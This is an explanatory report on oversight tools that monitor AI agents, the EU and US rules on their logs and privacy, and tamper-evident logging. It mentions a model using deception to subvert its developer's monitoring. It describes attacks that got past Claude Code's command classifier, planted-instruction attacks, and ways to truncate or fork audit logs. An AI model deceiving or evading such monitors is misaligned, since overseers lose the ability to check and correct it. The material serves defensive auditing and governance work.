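# Transparency, accountability and privacy in AI tools that oversee other AI

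## What oversight tools do and what is asked of them

An AI oversight tool is an AI system that watches, screens, tests or summarises the behaviour or use of another AI system. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, depend on these tools because there is too much traffic for their staff to read. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) reports that the screening models at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have to process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic also sells Claude Code, a coding agent that carries out programming tasks by running commands and editing files, with little human input between steps. Its users approve 97% of the permission requests they see, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) takes this as a sign that many of them click through without reading.

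Oversight tools read private conversations, source code and company records, and their output can halt work or close somebody's account. People therefore expect the tools themselves to be transparent, accountable and sparing with data. These requirements are too broad to test until someone turns them into questions with checkable answers.

### Four kinds of tool

A **real-time classifier** checks an interaction while it is happening and can stop it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that oversees a coding agent. Before the agent runs a shell command or contacts an outside service, a second model reads the user's messages and the proposed action, then outputs a single token, either "block" or "allow". If it outputs "block", it runs again on the same input with an instruction to reason carefully first. If the second run also blocks the action, the agent receives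 the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and asks a human. File reads and edits inside the project skip the check.

This classifier reads only part of the session. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose, which might contain a persuasive excuse for a bad command, and the results that tools return, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. (A separate probe scans those results.) Anthropic did this for security, but it also keeps some personal data from the classifier. But after Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, found attacks that got past the classifier, Anthropic strengthened it mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public.

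A **transcript monitor** reads whole interactions, usually afterwards, and looks for harm that no single step reveals. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website, which could be a software test or one of thousands of clicks in an advertising fraud. The paper's monitor first summarizes each exchange, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, typically all from one user, and writes a report with a harm rating and citations to the original exchanges. Staff who find the report worrying read the cited exchanges and a random sample of others before they act. The output is prose about an identifiable person's activity, and Anthropic applies the same access controls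 to the summaries as to the original exchanges.

Both of these are monitors, which from here on means tools that read the inputs, outputs or actions of a running AI system and flag interactions that may break a rule. Official usage is broader. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts any kind of measurement after deployment as monitoring.

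A **usage-summary tool** describes how large numbers of people use a model, and its output is meant to cover only groups. Anthropic's version, Clio, sorts conversations into broad topic clusters. *Clio Privacy Preserving Insights into Real World AI Use*, the paper that introduced it, excludes business customers from its published results. It also describes how Anthropic used Clio to detect coordinated misuse that was invisible in any one conversation, so summarising use can overlap with policing it.

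An **evaluation tool** tests a model in staged situations. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 and has used on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tester supplies short written instructions and an "auditor" model acts out the scenario with the model under test, including invented tools and tool results. A "judge" model then reads the transcript and scores it on scales from 0 to 1 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Privacy is a smaller concern for this tool than independence, because the made-up scenarios don't need anyone's real data, while a company that grades its own models with its own tool can raise doubts about the results. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

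### A bank and the parties around it

Suppose a bank gives its engineers a coding agent, and a monitor reads all 100,000 sessions the agent runs in a day. That scale is plausible. Citi has begun rolling out a coding agent to 40,000 developers, according to American Banker's *Citi is rolling out agentic AI to its 40,000 developers*, and 100,000 sessions a day would be two and a half per developer. Goldman Sachs has about 12,000 engineers, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Goldman Sachs' tech boss says tracking individual AI usage isn't useful* (2026). PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) reports that Goldman largely limits Claude Code and GitHub's coding tools to engineers and quantitative specialists.

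A session holds the engineer's requests, the agent's commands, and the data the agent retrieved from files and databases. That data can include proprietary code, a password someone left in a configuration file, or a few rows from a table of mortgage customers. The monitor therefore reads data about the engineers, who at least know they are using an agent, and about the bank's customers, who probably don't know about the agent or the monitor.

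The operator runs the monitor. In this example, it is the AI provider, which also supplies the agent. The bank is the customer, and customers often set part of the policy. In Claude Code, administrators can turn off the automatic check for the whole organisation, list the systems it should trust, and add actions it must always refuse. The overseen AI is the coding agent. It cannot be held accountable, but what it writes can sway a monitor that reads it. The last party is the outside auditor, who belongs to neither the provider nor the bank. Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs filled roughly this role for Anthropic, with Trajectory Labs running a commissioned test of planted-instruction attacks. An auditor whom the provider picks and briefs is better than none, but a sceptical bank might want to choose its own.

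### Transparency

Transparency depends on whether the operator discloses that the tool exists, what its written policy is, and how often it errs. How much the operator needs to disclose depends on who is asking. An engineer needs to know that a monitor reads the session and what it forbids. The bank's risk department will want error rates as well, and an auditor may need the monitor's exact instructions.

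Claude Code's classifier does well on transparency. Any user can print its default rules with one command, and Anthropic has published the share of dangerous actions it misses and the share of harmless ones it blocks (the false positive rate). However, the false positive rate comes from 10,000 commands issued by Anthropic employees' agents, so it may not hold for a bank, whose code may be quite different. Sumers and colleagues disclose less about their transcript monitor. They explain the method but withhold the exact prompt to make the summariser harder to attack.

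Disclosure is also more useful when someone else can check it. Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examines what developers disclose about how well this works. It recommends that they report five indicators, each of which has already been disclosed by at least one leading developer. But the disclosures rest largely on the developers' own evaluations, so the paper also recommends an audit with deeper access, by evaluators who work inside the companies or by an independent verification body.

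### Accountability

Accountability depends on who answers for a flag or a miss, whether anyone can reconstruct the decision, and whether the person it affects can appeal. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, say it requires identifiable actors, a way to question them, the possibility of consequences, and records that make actions traceable. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations. They define auditability as the property of a system that keeps enough trustworthy evidence to do this, and auditing as the process of examining that evidence. They argue that accountability is impossible without auditability. That seems right, but auditability doesn't guarantee accountability,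 since a bank could keep excellent records that nobody has a duty to read.

Ojewale and colleagues use a retail banking scenario to show how reconstruction fails. A customer follows a chatbot's mortgage advice, and the underwriters later find the product unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version, prompt templates and settings were in use that day, who approved the release, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many companies, those facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Investigators would need the same facts about a monitor to resolve a dispute over one of its flags.

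Appeal is easy when only one command is at stake, because the agent retries and a human eventually steps in. It is harder when a flag leads to a warning or a terminated account, both of which Anthropic lists among its enforcement measures, or when the bank passes the flag to an engineer's manager. Volume adds to the difficulty, since the bank would have about 1,000 mistaken flags to sort out every day if the monitor wrongly flagged one harmless session in a hundred.

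When an oversight tool misses a dangerous action, there may be nobody to complain until the damage surfaces. It is also hard to say who is to blame. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. If the classifier allows the overwrite, the fault could lie with the user's vague request, the agent's overreach or the classifier's error, so someone has to decide in advance who is responsible for such cases.

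### Logs and audit records

A log is any running record a system keeps of events. An audit record is a log entry built to serve as evidence, so it is structured, attributable to someone, and protected against change. Ordinary usage blurs the two. NIST's security glossary, for example, defines *audit log* both as "a chronological record of system activities" and as a record that provides "documentary evidence of specific events".

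Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, distinguishes logs from audit records by who reads them. Programmers write logs to help other programmers find faults, and each programmer decides what to include. An audit record is for an outsider who reads it much later, perhaps with access to only some of the files. It therefore needs the same fields every time and must be tamper-evident, so that later changes can be detected. Tallam's audit record contains the chain of people and agents under whose authority the action took place, the decision, the policy clauses behind it, whether each control carried out the decision, links to related records, and a cryptographic seal.

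Nian and colleagues show what goes wrong without such fields. If a log records that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned, an auditor cannot tell what happened. If it records that an agent sent an email but omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier draft and that a human approved the revision, the auditor cannot distinguish a compliant action from an attempt to get around the rule.

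They also prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the only possible verdict is "undecidable", however many events the system logged. For example, if the bank forbade changes to its live databases without prior approval but nobody recorded approvals, a log of every command from all 100,000 sessions could not show whether the agent obeyed.

Records are also expected to be complete, meaning that they include every event that should have been recorded. Tallam requires that a missing record look different from a moment when nothing happened, because an investigator who confuses the two will draw false conclusions. This is difficult to achieve, and Nian and colleagues concede that their coverage measure alone cannot distinguish a step that never occurred from one that the system failed to record.

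### Privacy

The privacy questions are what the tool collects, who sees it, for what purpose, and for how long. The principle behind them is data minimisation, which means collecting, keeping and showing no more personal data than the stated purpose requires. It also applies to audit records. Under a NIST control reproduced in *AU-3 Content of Audit Records*, organisations are to limit the personal information in those records to elements identified in a privacy risk assessment.

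Providers differ in what data they collect for oversight. For Claude's computer-use feature, Anthropic collects screenshots and the user's inputs and outputs, keeps them to help enforce its usage policy, and by default deletes the screenshots within 30 days, according to *What Personal Data May Be Processed by Computer Use?* OpenAI is testing a monitor meant to send the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

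Purpose may be the hardest of these to pin down at a bank. JPMorgan sorts its developers into "non", "light" and "heavy" users of AI tools. The bank says this shows how much the tools are used, but eFinancialCareers found insiders who doubt that explanation. A monitor that reads every coding session would collect far more detailed information for ranking staff than a count of logins. If the bank says the monitor is meant to catch dangerous commands, engineers need some assurance that its records won't be used in their performance reviews.

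### Where the demands conflict

At the bank, a full record of each session lets an investigator reconstruct a disputed flag, but it also preserves the passwords and mortgage data that minimisation would leave out. If the bank publishes the monitor's rules, engineers can see what it forbids, but so can attackers, who learn what to avoid. An outside auditor can judge the monitor properly only by seeing real sessions, which contain information the bank has promised to keep confidential. Rao and colleagues cite data-protection law and privacy commitments to business customers as obstacles to sharing such logs.

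## What laws, standards and official guidance require

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a statute specifically for AI oversight tools, so operators have to work out their duties from laws on AI systems in general, on personal data and on particular crimes. Sometimes one of these laws requires an operator to keep a file that another requires it to delete. The European rules are the most detailed, so suppose that the bank with the coding agent does business in the EU.

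### Logs, human overseers and incident reports

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its most demanding duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a loan or a job. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. In the bank example, the AI company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

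*Article 12*, the logging rule in the European Commission's official online copy, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their life. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, and events that the provider and the deployer need for their monitoring. The rule lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification systems, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. For other high-risk systems, the provider works out which events are relevant.

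Article 12 of the EU AI Act only requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", which leaves a lot of room in deciding what to record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that the article does not specify which records would show whether a particular claim is true, such as a firm's assurance that a person approves every external email. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual log of inputs, outputs, timestamps and tool calls falls short of the article wherever people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor delegation. Recording roles and delegation as well is good design, but it is a stretch to say the law requires it, and it would mean recording more of what employees do.

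Two further articles set how long logs must be kept. Article 19 (in the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, an AI risk nonprofit) applies to providers, and the Commission's *Article 26* applies to deployers. Both require them to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. If the AI company hosts the monitor and passes only flags to the bank, the bank may control little more than the flags, in which case most of the duty falls on the AI company.

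The Commission's *Article 14* requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An AI monitor can help them but can't replace them, because the article requires oversight by "natural persons".

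The AI Act also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of putting that term into a statute. The Act doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch. A firm could train its engineers about automation bias and still get very little oversight from them if they approve nearly all of an agent's requests, as Claude Code's users do.

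After a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system must report to the national authority. The Commission's *Article 73* allows at most 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. If an AI monitor is part of a high-risk system and misses something, the operator may therefore have to notify the authorities before rewriting the monitor's instructions.

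### Which duties apply now

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them but did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly meant to give companies the technical standards before the requirements begin.

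| Duty | Who must act | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection (GDPR) | Whoever decides why and how to process personal data | 25 May 2018 |
| Incident reports for the most capable general-purpose models (AI Act, Article 55) | Model provider | 2 August 2025 |
| Incident reports for high-risk systems (Article 73) | System provider | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Safeguards against sexual abuse imagery (Article 5) | System provider | 2 December 2026 |
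| Logging, human oversight and log-keeping (Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices |

The duty to report incidents under Article 73 starts on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, and the Omnibus did not change that date. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't start until December 2027, so for sixteen months providers will have a duty to report incidents in a category of systems that does not yet legally exist. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on this duty by August 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on a draft that September. Article 55 already applies, and the law firm Latham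 & Watkins explains that it requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to notify the authorities of serious incidents.

An EU ban that started on 2 December 2026 comes closest to making oversight tools compulsory. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of a system's design, the provider breaks the law unless it has "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures". Examples in the law's preamble include prompt guardrails, content classifiers and abuse detection. The preamble also suggests that providers who run their systems through a website could follow up and report misuse, in full compliance with privacy law, but it doesn't specify how long they may keep the evidence.

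When the high-risk rules start, systems already on the market will stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Operators often replace a monitor's underlying model, which could end the exemption, but the Omnibus does not settle whether this counts as a significant change.

### Whether an oversight tool is high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) set out two ways a system can qualify as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Either it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, or it serves one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

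The European Parliament and Council's new definition of "safety component" covers a component meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. A monitor may fit this definition, but this route to high-risk status applies only to products that come under listed EU safety laws and need a third-party assessment. A monitor that can halt an AI-controlled surgical device might qualify, but the bank's monitor does not, because coding software isn't such a product.

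Annex III lists the use of AI to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, but not the oversight of other AI systems. A monitor meant to catch dangerous commands falls outside that description, but it would probably be covered if the bank started to rank engineers by the monitor's flags. The bank would then have to inform the engineers and their representatives. It would also take on the duties of a provider, because it changed the system's purpose. The AI company would normally have to help with documentation and technical access, but not if it had clearly specified that its tool must not be turned into a high-risk system. Such a clause could leave the bank with duties that it has no practical means of fulfilling.

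A monitor can also be part of someone else's high-risk system. Suppose the bank uses an agent to assess mortgage applicants, and a monitor blocks some of its actions. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines extend to interconnected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. On that reading, a monitor that intervenes while the agent works is probably included, but one that only reads transcripts the next day is harder to classify. If an outside supplier provides the monitor, the provider of the whole system must have a written agreement with that supplier about information and technical access.

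### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Its main duties fall on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. The bank is normally the controller of its engineers' sessions and the AI company its processor. But if the AI company reads sessions to enforce its own usage policy, it chooses the purpose and so becomes a controller for that reading. A mortgage customer whose details appeared in a session might then have to contact both the bank and an AI company she has never heard of.

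Article 5 of the GDPR contains the principles that matter most for monitors:

- Purpose limitation: the bank must collect data for specified purposes and may not reuse it for incompatible ones. Using a security monitor's records in pay reviews would be hard to defend.
- Data minimisation: a monitor that needs only the agent's commands shouldn't also receive the customer table.
- Storage limitation: the bank may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. The article gives no number of days.

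The same article makes the controller responsible for demonstrating its compliance, so even the law that limits records requires some.

Article 25 of the GDPR requires organisations to build data protection principles into their systems. By default, a system must process only the data needed for each purpose, which limits how much is collected, how long it is stored and who can access it. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Guidelines that the European Data Protection Board endorsed in 2018 list systematic monitoring of employees' activities as an example that probably needs an assessment. A bank that uses an AI monitor to read 100,000 engineering sessions a day should expect to write one.

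Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply, for example when a decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human intervention and contest the result. Closing an account or dismissing an engineer may well have significant enough effects to count, though blocking one shell command does not.

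Having a manager sign off on each flag may not avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision where lenders drew heavily on it. A monitor's flag could be one too if managers nearly always follow it, though the court might treat flags differently from credit scores.

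The Omnibus created another difficulty for audits, because an outside auditor who wants to repeat an operator's bias test could find that the operator isn't allowed to share the data. To check whether its monitor wrongly flags some religious or ethnic groups more than others, an operator may need data about religion or ethnicity. The Omnibus now allows providers and deployers to process such data for bias testing, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They may not let other parties access it, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period has ended.

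A separate proposal would amend the GDPR. In July 2026, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that the proposal still had to go through the legislative process, after disagreement over its content delayed a vote.

### Keeping and deleting the same log

The bank's ordinary coding agent probably isn't high-risk, so the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't apply. This reduces the conflict with the GDPR, but it also means the bank can't use the minimum to justify keeping logs. The bank may still have good reasons to keep session logs, such as security or a dispute over a flag, and other financial or cybersecurity rules may require it to keep some of them. Where no rule sets a retention period, the bank has to choose one and justify it under the GDPR.

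The mortgage agent is different. Suppose it is 2028 and the high-risk rules apply. An applicant withdraws her application and, two months later, asks the bank to erase her data. Article 17 of the GDPR gives her a right to erasure if the bank no longer needs the data for its original purpose. But the right does not cover data the bank needs to comply with a legal obligation or to defend legal claims. The AI Act's duty to keep logs is a legal obligation, so the bank can refuse to delete the logs the Act requires.

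It is less clear which parts of the log the bank must keep. The monitor's transcript might contain the applicant's salary, her address and a query that returned forty other customers' records. Article 12 requires a record of relevant events, not a copy of everything the agent read. An entry with the time, the file number, the model version and the decision might be enough. The bank could then delete the contents and keep a verifiable record that the event took place.

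But an auditor may need the contents. Nian and colleagues showed that a log without a database query and its results can leave an auditor unable to tell what happened. The bank therefore has to decide field by field what to log, and neither law provides a list of fields.

How long to keep the logs is also uncertain. The privacy blog datenschutz notizen describes the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules, while the GDPR's upper limit depends on need. Financial law can extend the period considerably. EU investment rules, for example, require firms to keep records of communications about client orders for five years. Those rules don't cover mortgages, but logs might be kept for a similar time once they become part of a bank's regulatory files.

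Each law also makes exceptions for other legal requirements. The AI Act's retention rules apply unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise, and the GDPR's right to erasure doesn't apply where there is a legal obligation to keep the data. The general principle of storage limitation might therefore shorten the six-month minimum whenever the bank no longer needs the data. Alternatively, only a specific contrary rule might do so, in which case the six months would nearly always stand, because the GDPR sets no retention periods of its own. The second reading seems better, since the six months would hardly work as a minimum if a general principle could shorten it. The Court of Justice can't settle the point until the duty applies and someone brings a case.

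The European Parliament and Council did not resolve this. They confirmed that data protection law covers personal data processed under the AI Act, and that the Act does not affect the GDPR apart from specific exceptions. They also required the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, and those guidelines might eventually help. They gave the EU's AI Office a power that can override an ordinary deletion schedule. When one company or corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Office can generally order that company to keep any data the Office considers necessary to check compliance. This power could cover a coding agent and monitor from the company that trained the underlying model.

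### Reporting duties in the United States

US federal law has resolved the same conflict for one kind of material. Online service providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they have actual knowledge of it. Since Congress passed the REPORT Act in 2024, they must preserve what they reported for a year, up from 90 days, and limit which employees can see it. The largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report. The law can be this specific because it covers one type of content for one purpose.

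The law does not require providers to search for the material, so a company that never looks may have nothing to report. A company that runs a classifier over its traffic will probably find some, but the statute does not specify whether a classifier's flag that no human has checked counts as actual knowledge. A provider that does know of such material can't simply discard it, which is one reason promises of zero data retention tend to have exceptions.

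California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms.

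SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer can report this only if it notices the deception, which will be difficult if the monitor is its main source of evidence.

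The law does not require developers to publish everything an auditor would want, such as their monitors' error rates. Developers may also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years so that a regulator can ask for the missing parts later.

### Technical standards and expert guidance

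Standards are supposed to turn phrases such as "appropriate to the intended purpose" into things that engineers can build. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international project on AI system logging, and the European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight for the AI Act. Once the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

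The European Parliament and Council cited delays in preparing standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Zhao, who reviewed guidance current in September 2026, says the work on logging is still at the drafting stage. A bank preparing for December 2027 therefore has to design its logs without a finished standard.

The drafts that Zhao reviewed also have gaps. One from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, would require tamper-evident audit records for AI agents. Its seven minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. A log that met this minimum could show that the mortgage agent had sent an applicant's file without showing who received it. A NIST draft on documentation covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, even though a monitor's behaviour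 also depends on its instructions and the data it receives.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an international agreement on the subject. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including some from AI companies, governments and universities. Its companion report on AI agents lists ten principles for managing risk, including auditability, traceable identity and human oversight. According to that report, the evidence behind these principles varies considerably in maturity.

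Bengio and colleagues report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, including for safety evaluations. They warn that human operators may struggle to understand and verify this oversight, and they call for research into ways to verify it. They present the document as a scientific consensus rather than a policy document, and it has no legal force. It is good evidence that experts consider the problem unsolved, but it contains no specific test for operators to pass.

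NIST's guidance on monitoring, by Rao and colleagues, is also voluntary. They first drafted categories of monitoring from 23 papers. In April and May 2025, NIST held three workshops, which drew about 200 outside experts as well as specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The team expanded its reading to 87 papers by following citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted participants' comments into categories and problems, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers.

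The final list has six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Privacy doesn't have its own category, but comes up as an obstacle to sharing logs. Rao and colleagues say it is difficult to record events across distributed infrastructure. The bank would have this problem, because a single session might leave traces on an engineer's laptop, the AI company's servers and the bank's database. Rao and colleagues also leave open how to balance automated monitoring against monitoring that humans check.

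The method suits a survey of what practitioners find difficult, but it can't show how common each problem is because the list depends on who attended and which papers the team found. Participants repeatedly asked for more guidance on monitoring methods, so even specialists seem to find the existing advice insufficient.

### Showing compliance

The AI Act requires effective human oversight, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily check this. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works, but it is much harder to confirm that the person beside it understands the system and would press the button in time.

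The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies present an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It says the evidence should include a named reviewer, the events that trigger intervention and a record of what happened. It also finds that most medium-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover their AI systems.

Zhao proposes a stricter approach in which the operator specifies, before anyone examines the evidence, the exact policy and version, the actions and period covered, the records required, who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The bank would replace "we log everything the agent does" with a claim about particular actions in a particular month, which an auditor could check against named records. The statutes and guidelines establish operators' duties, but they are not evidence that any monitor now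 in use meets them.

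## What tamper-evident records can and cannot prove

To check what the bank's coding agent or its monitor did in a given month, an auditor usually has to rely on logs that the bank or the AI company wrote. Either company or an intruder might want to change these logs after an incident. Cryptographers have been developing ways to detect such changes since the 1990s. Their methods work well, but they protect only what somebody recorded.

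### Hash chains

A hash function H turns any text or file into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The same input always gives the same hash, a tiny change to the input gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash.

A hash chain ties each log entry to everything before it. If rᵢ is the record of event i, then

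hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the monitor writes four records about one coding session. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Record | Original hash | Hash after a change to record 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent asks to delete a customer table | 3f1a | 3f1a |
| 2. Monitor blocks the command | b27c | 90d4 |
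| 3. Agent asks again with a different command | 5e08 | c61f |
| 4. Monitor allows it | d943 | 27ab |

If somebody changes "blocks" to "allows" in record 2, its hash changes. Each record's hash is part of the input for the next, so every later hash changes too. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find that the results don't match the stored hashes.

The forger can get around this by replacing the stored hashes as well. Nothing in the formula is secret, so anybody can calculate a new, consistent chain. Only someone who had kept the old final hash, d943, would notice.

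Deleting record 4 is even easier, because records 1 to 3 still form a valid chain and nothing suggests that a fourth existed. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*. They expect intruders to try it because the newest entries describe the break-in. At the bank, a truncation attack would remove the evidence of the monitor's mistake. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed both at the last entry.

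The remedy is to give the latest hash to an independent witness. If the AI company writes the log, the witness could be the bank, a timestamping service or a public blockchain. The witness receives only 32 bytes, so it learns practically nothing about the sessions. The operator can still rewrite entries made since the last handover without being detected. If an agent produces one event a second and hands over a hash every 100 events, up to 100 seconds of entries are open to rewriting. The operator could also delay a handover while it rewrites the log, so someone has to check that the hashes arrive on time.

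Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection as 0 (none), 1 (append-only), 2 (hash-chained) or 3 (signed). Even a digitally signed log still needs a witness. A signature lets an outsider confirm who issued an entry, but an operator that holds the signing key can rewrite the whole chain and sign it again.

### Keys that an intruder can steal

An intruder who takes over the logging machine may also get its secret keys. With forward integrity, the intruder still cannot change entries made before the break-in without being detected. Ma and Tsudik credit the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with the first definition. Bellare and Yee's work on the subject dates from 1997 and includes *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001).

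*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to make logs tamper-evident with little computation. The logging machine shares a starting key with a trusted server. After each entry, it runs the key through a one-way function to get the next key, then erases the old one. Each entry carries a code that depends on the current key. An intruder who steals the thousandth key can't work back to the 999th, so they can't forge the code on an earlier entry. The server has the starting key, so it can calculate all the others and check every code. The scheme also encrypts the entries, so the intruder can't read the old ones.

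Ma and Tsudik found that an attacker can still delete entries from the end of the log if the server hasn't received them. An inspector who reads the log on the machine may also accept altered entries, because only the server can check each code. Their solution combines the signatures of all entries into one, which fails verification if any entry is removed.

Forward integrity assumes an honest operator whose machine is later compromised. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) instead treat whoever runs the log as untrustworthy from the start. This fits the bank's situation better, because an AI company whose monitor let an agent delete a customer table has a reason to alter the log.

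### Merkle trees

Checking a long chain is slow because the auditor has to process every entry between two known hashes. A Merkle tree is much faster. The operator hashes each record, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until only one hash, the root, remains. To prove that a record belongs to the tree, the operator supplies the record and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the auditor recalculates the root. Each level halves the number of hashes, so a million records need about 20 levels, and the inclusion proof is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with 32-byte hashes. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach needed 3 KB to prove that an event was present, where a classic hash chain might need 800 MB.

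Inclusion proofs also help with privacy. The bank could prove that the record of one disputed flag is authentic without showing the auditor any other session.

The root changes whenever the log grows, so a dishonest operator could show one history to the bank and another to a regulator, each with a valid tree. Crosby and Wallach's design lets auditors demand proof that a newer root extends an older one. The operator sends just enough hashes to recalculate both roots, which it can't do if it has rewritten the shared part. To detect separate histories, the people who hold the roots also have to compare them, or the operator has to publish them where everyone sees the same ones. Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten forked logs, and neither the chain nor the tree exposed them, but comparison with roots published on a blockchain exposed all ten.

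Tamper-evident records reveal tampering only if someone checks them. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible auditor and point out that an operator can safely tamper with any entry it knows nobody will audit.

### Events that nobody recorded

Hash chains, signatures and Merkle trees show whether entries have changed since they were written, but not whether the record is complete. If the monitor never recorded that it allowed the second command, there is no entry to alter and every hash is still correct.

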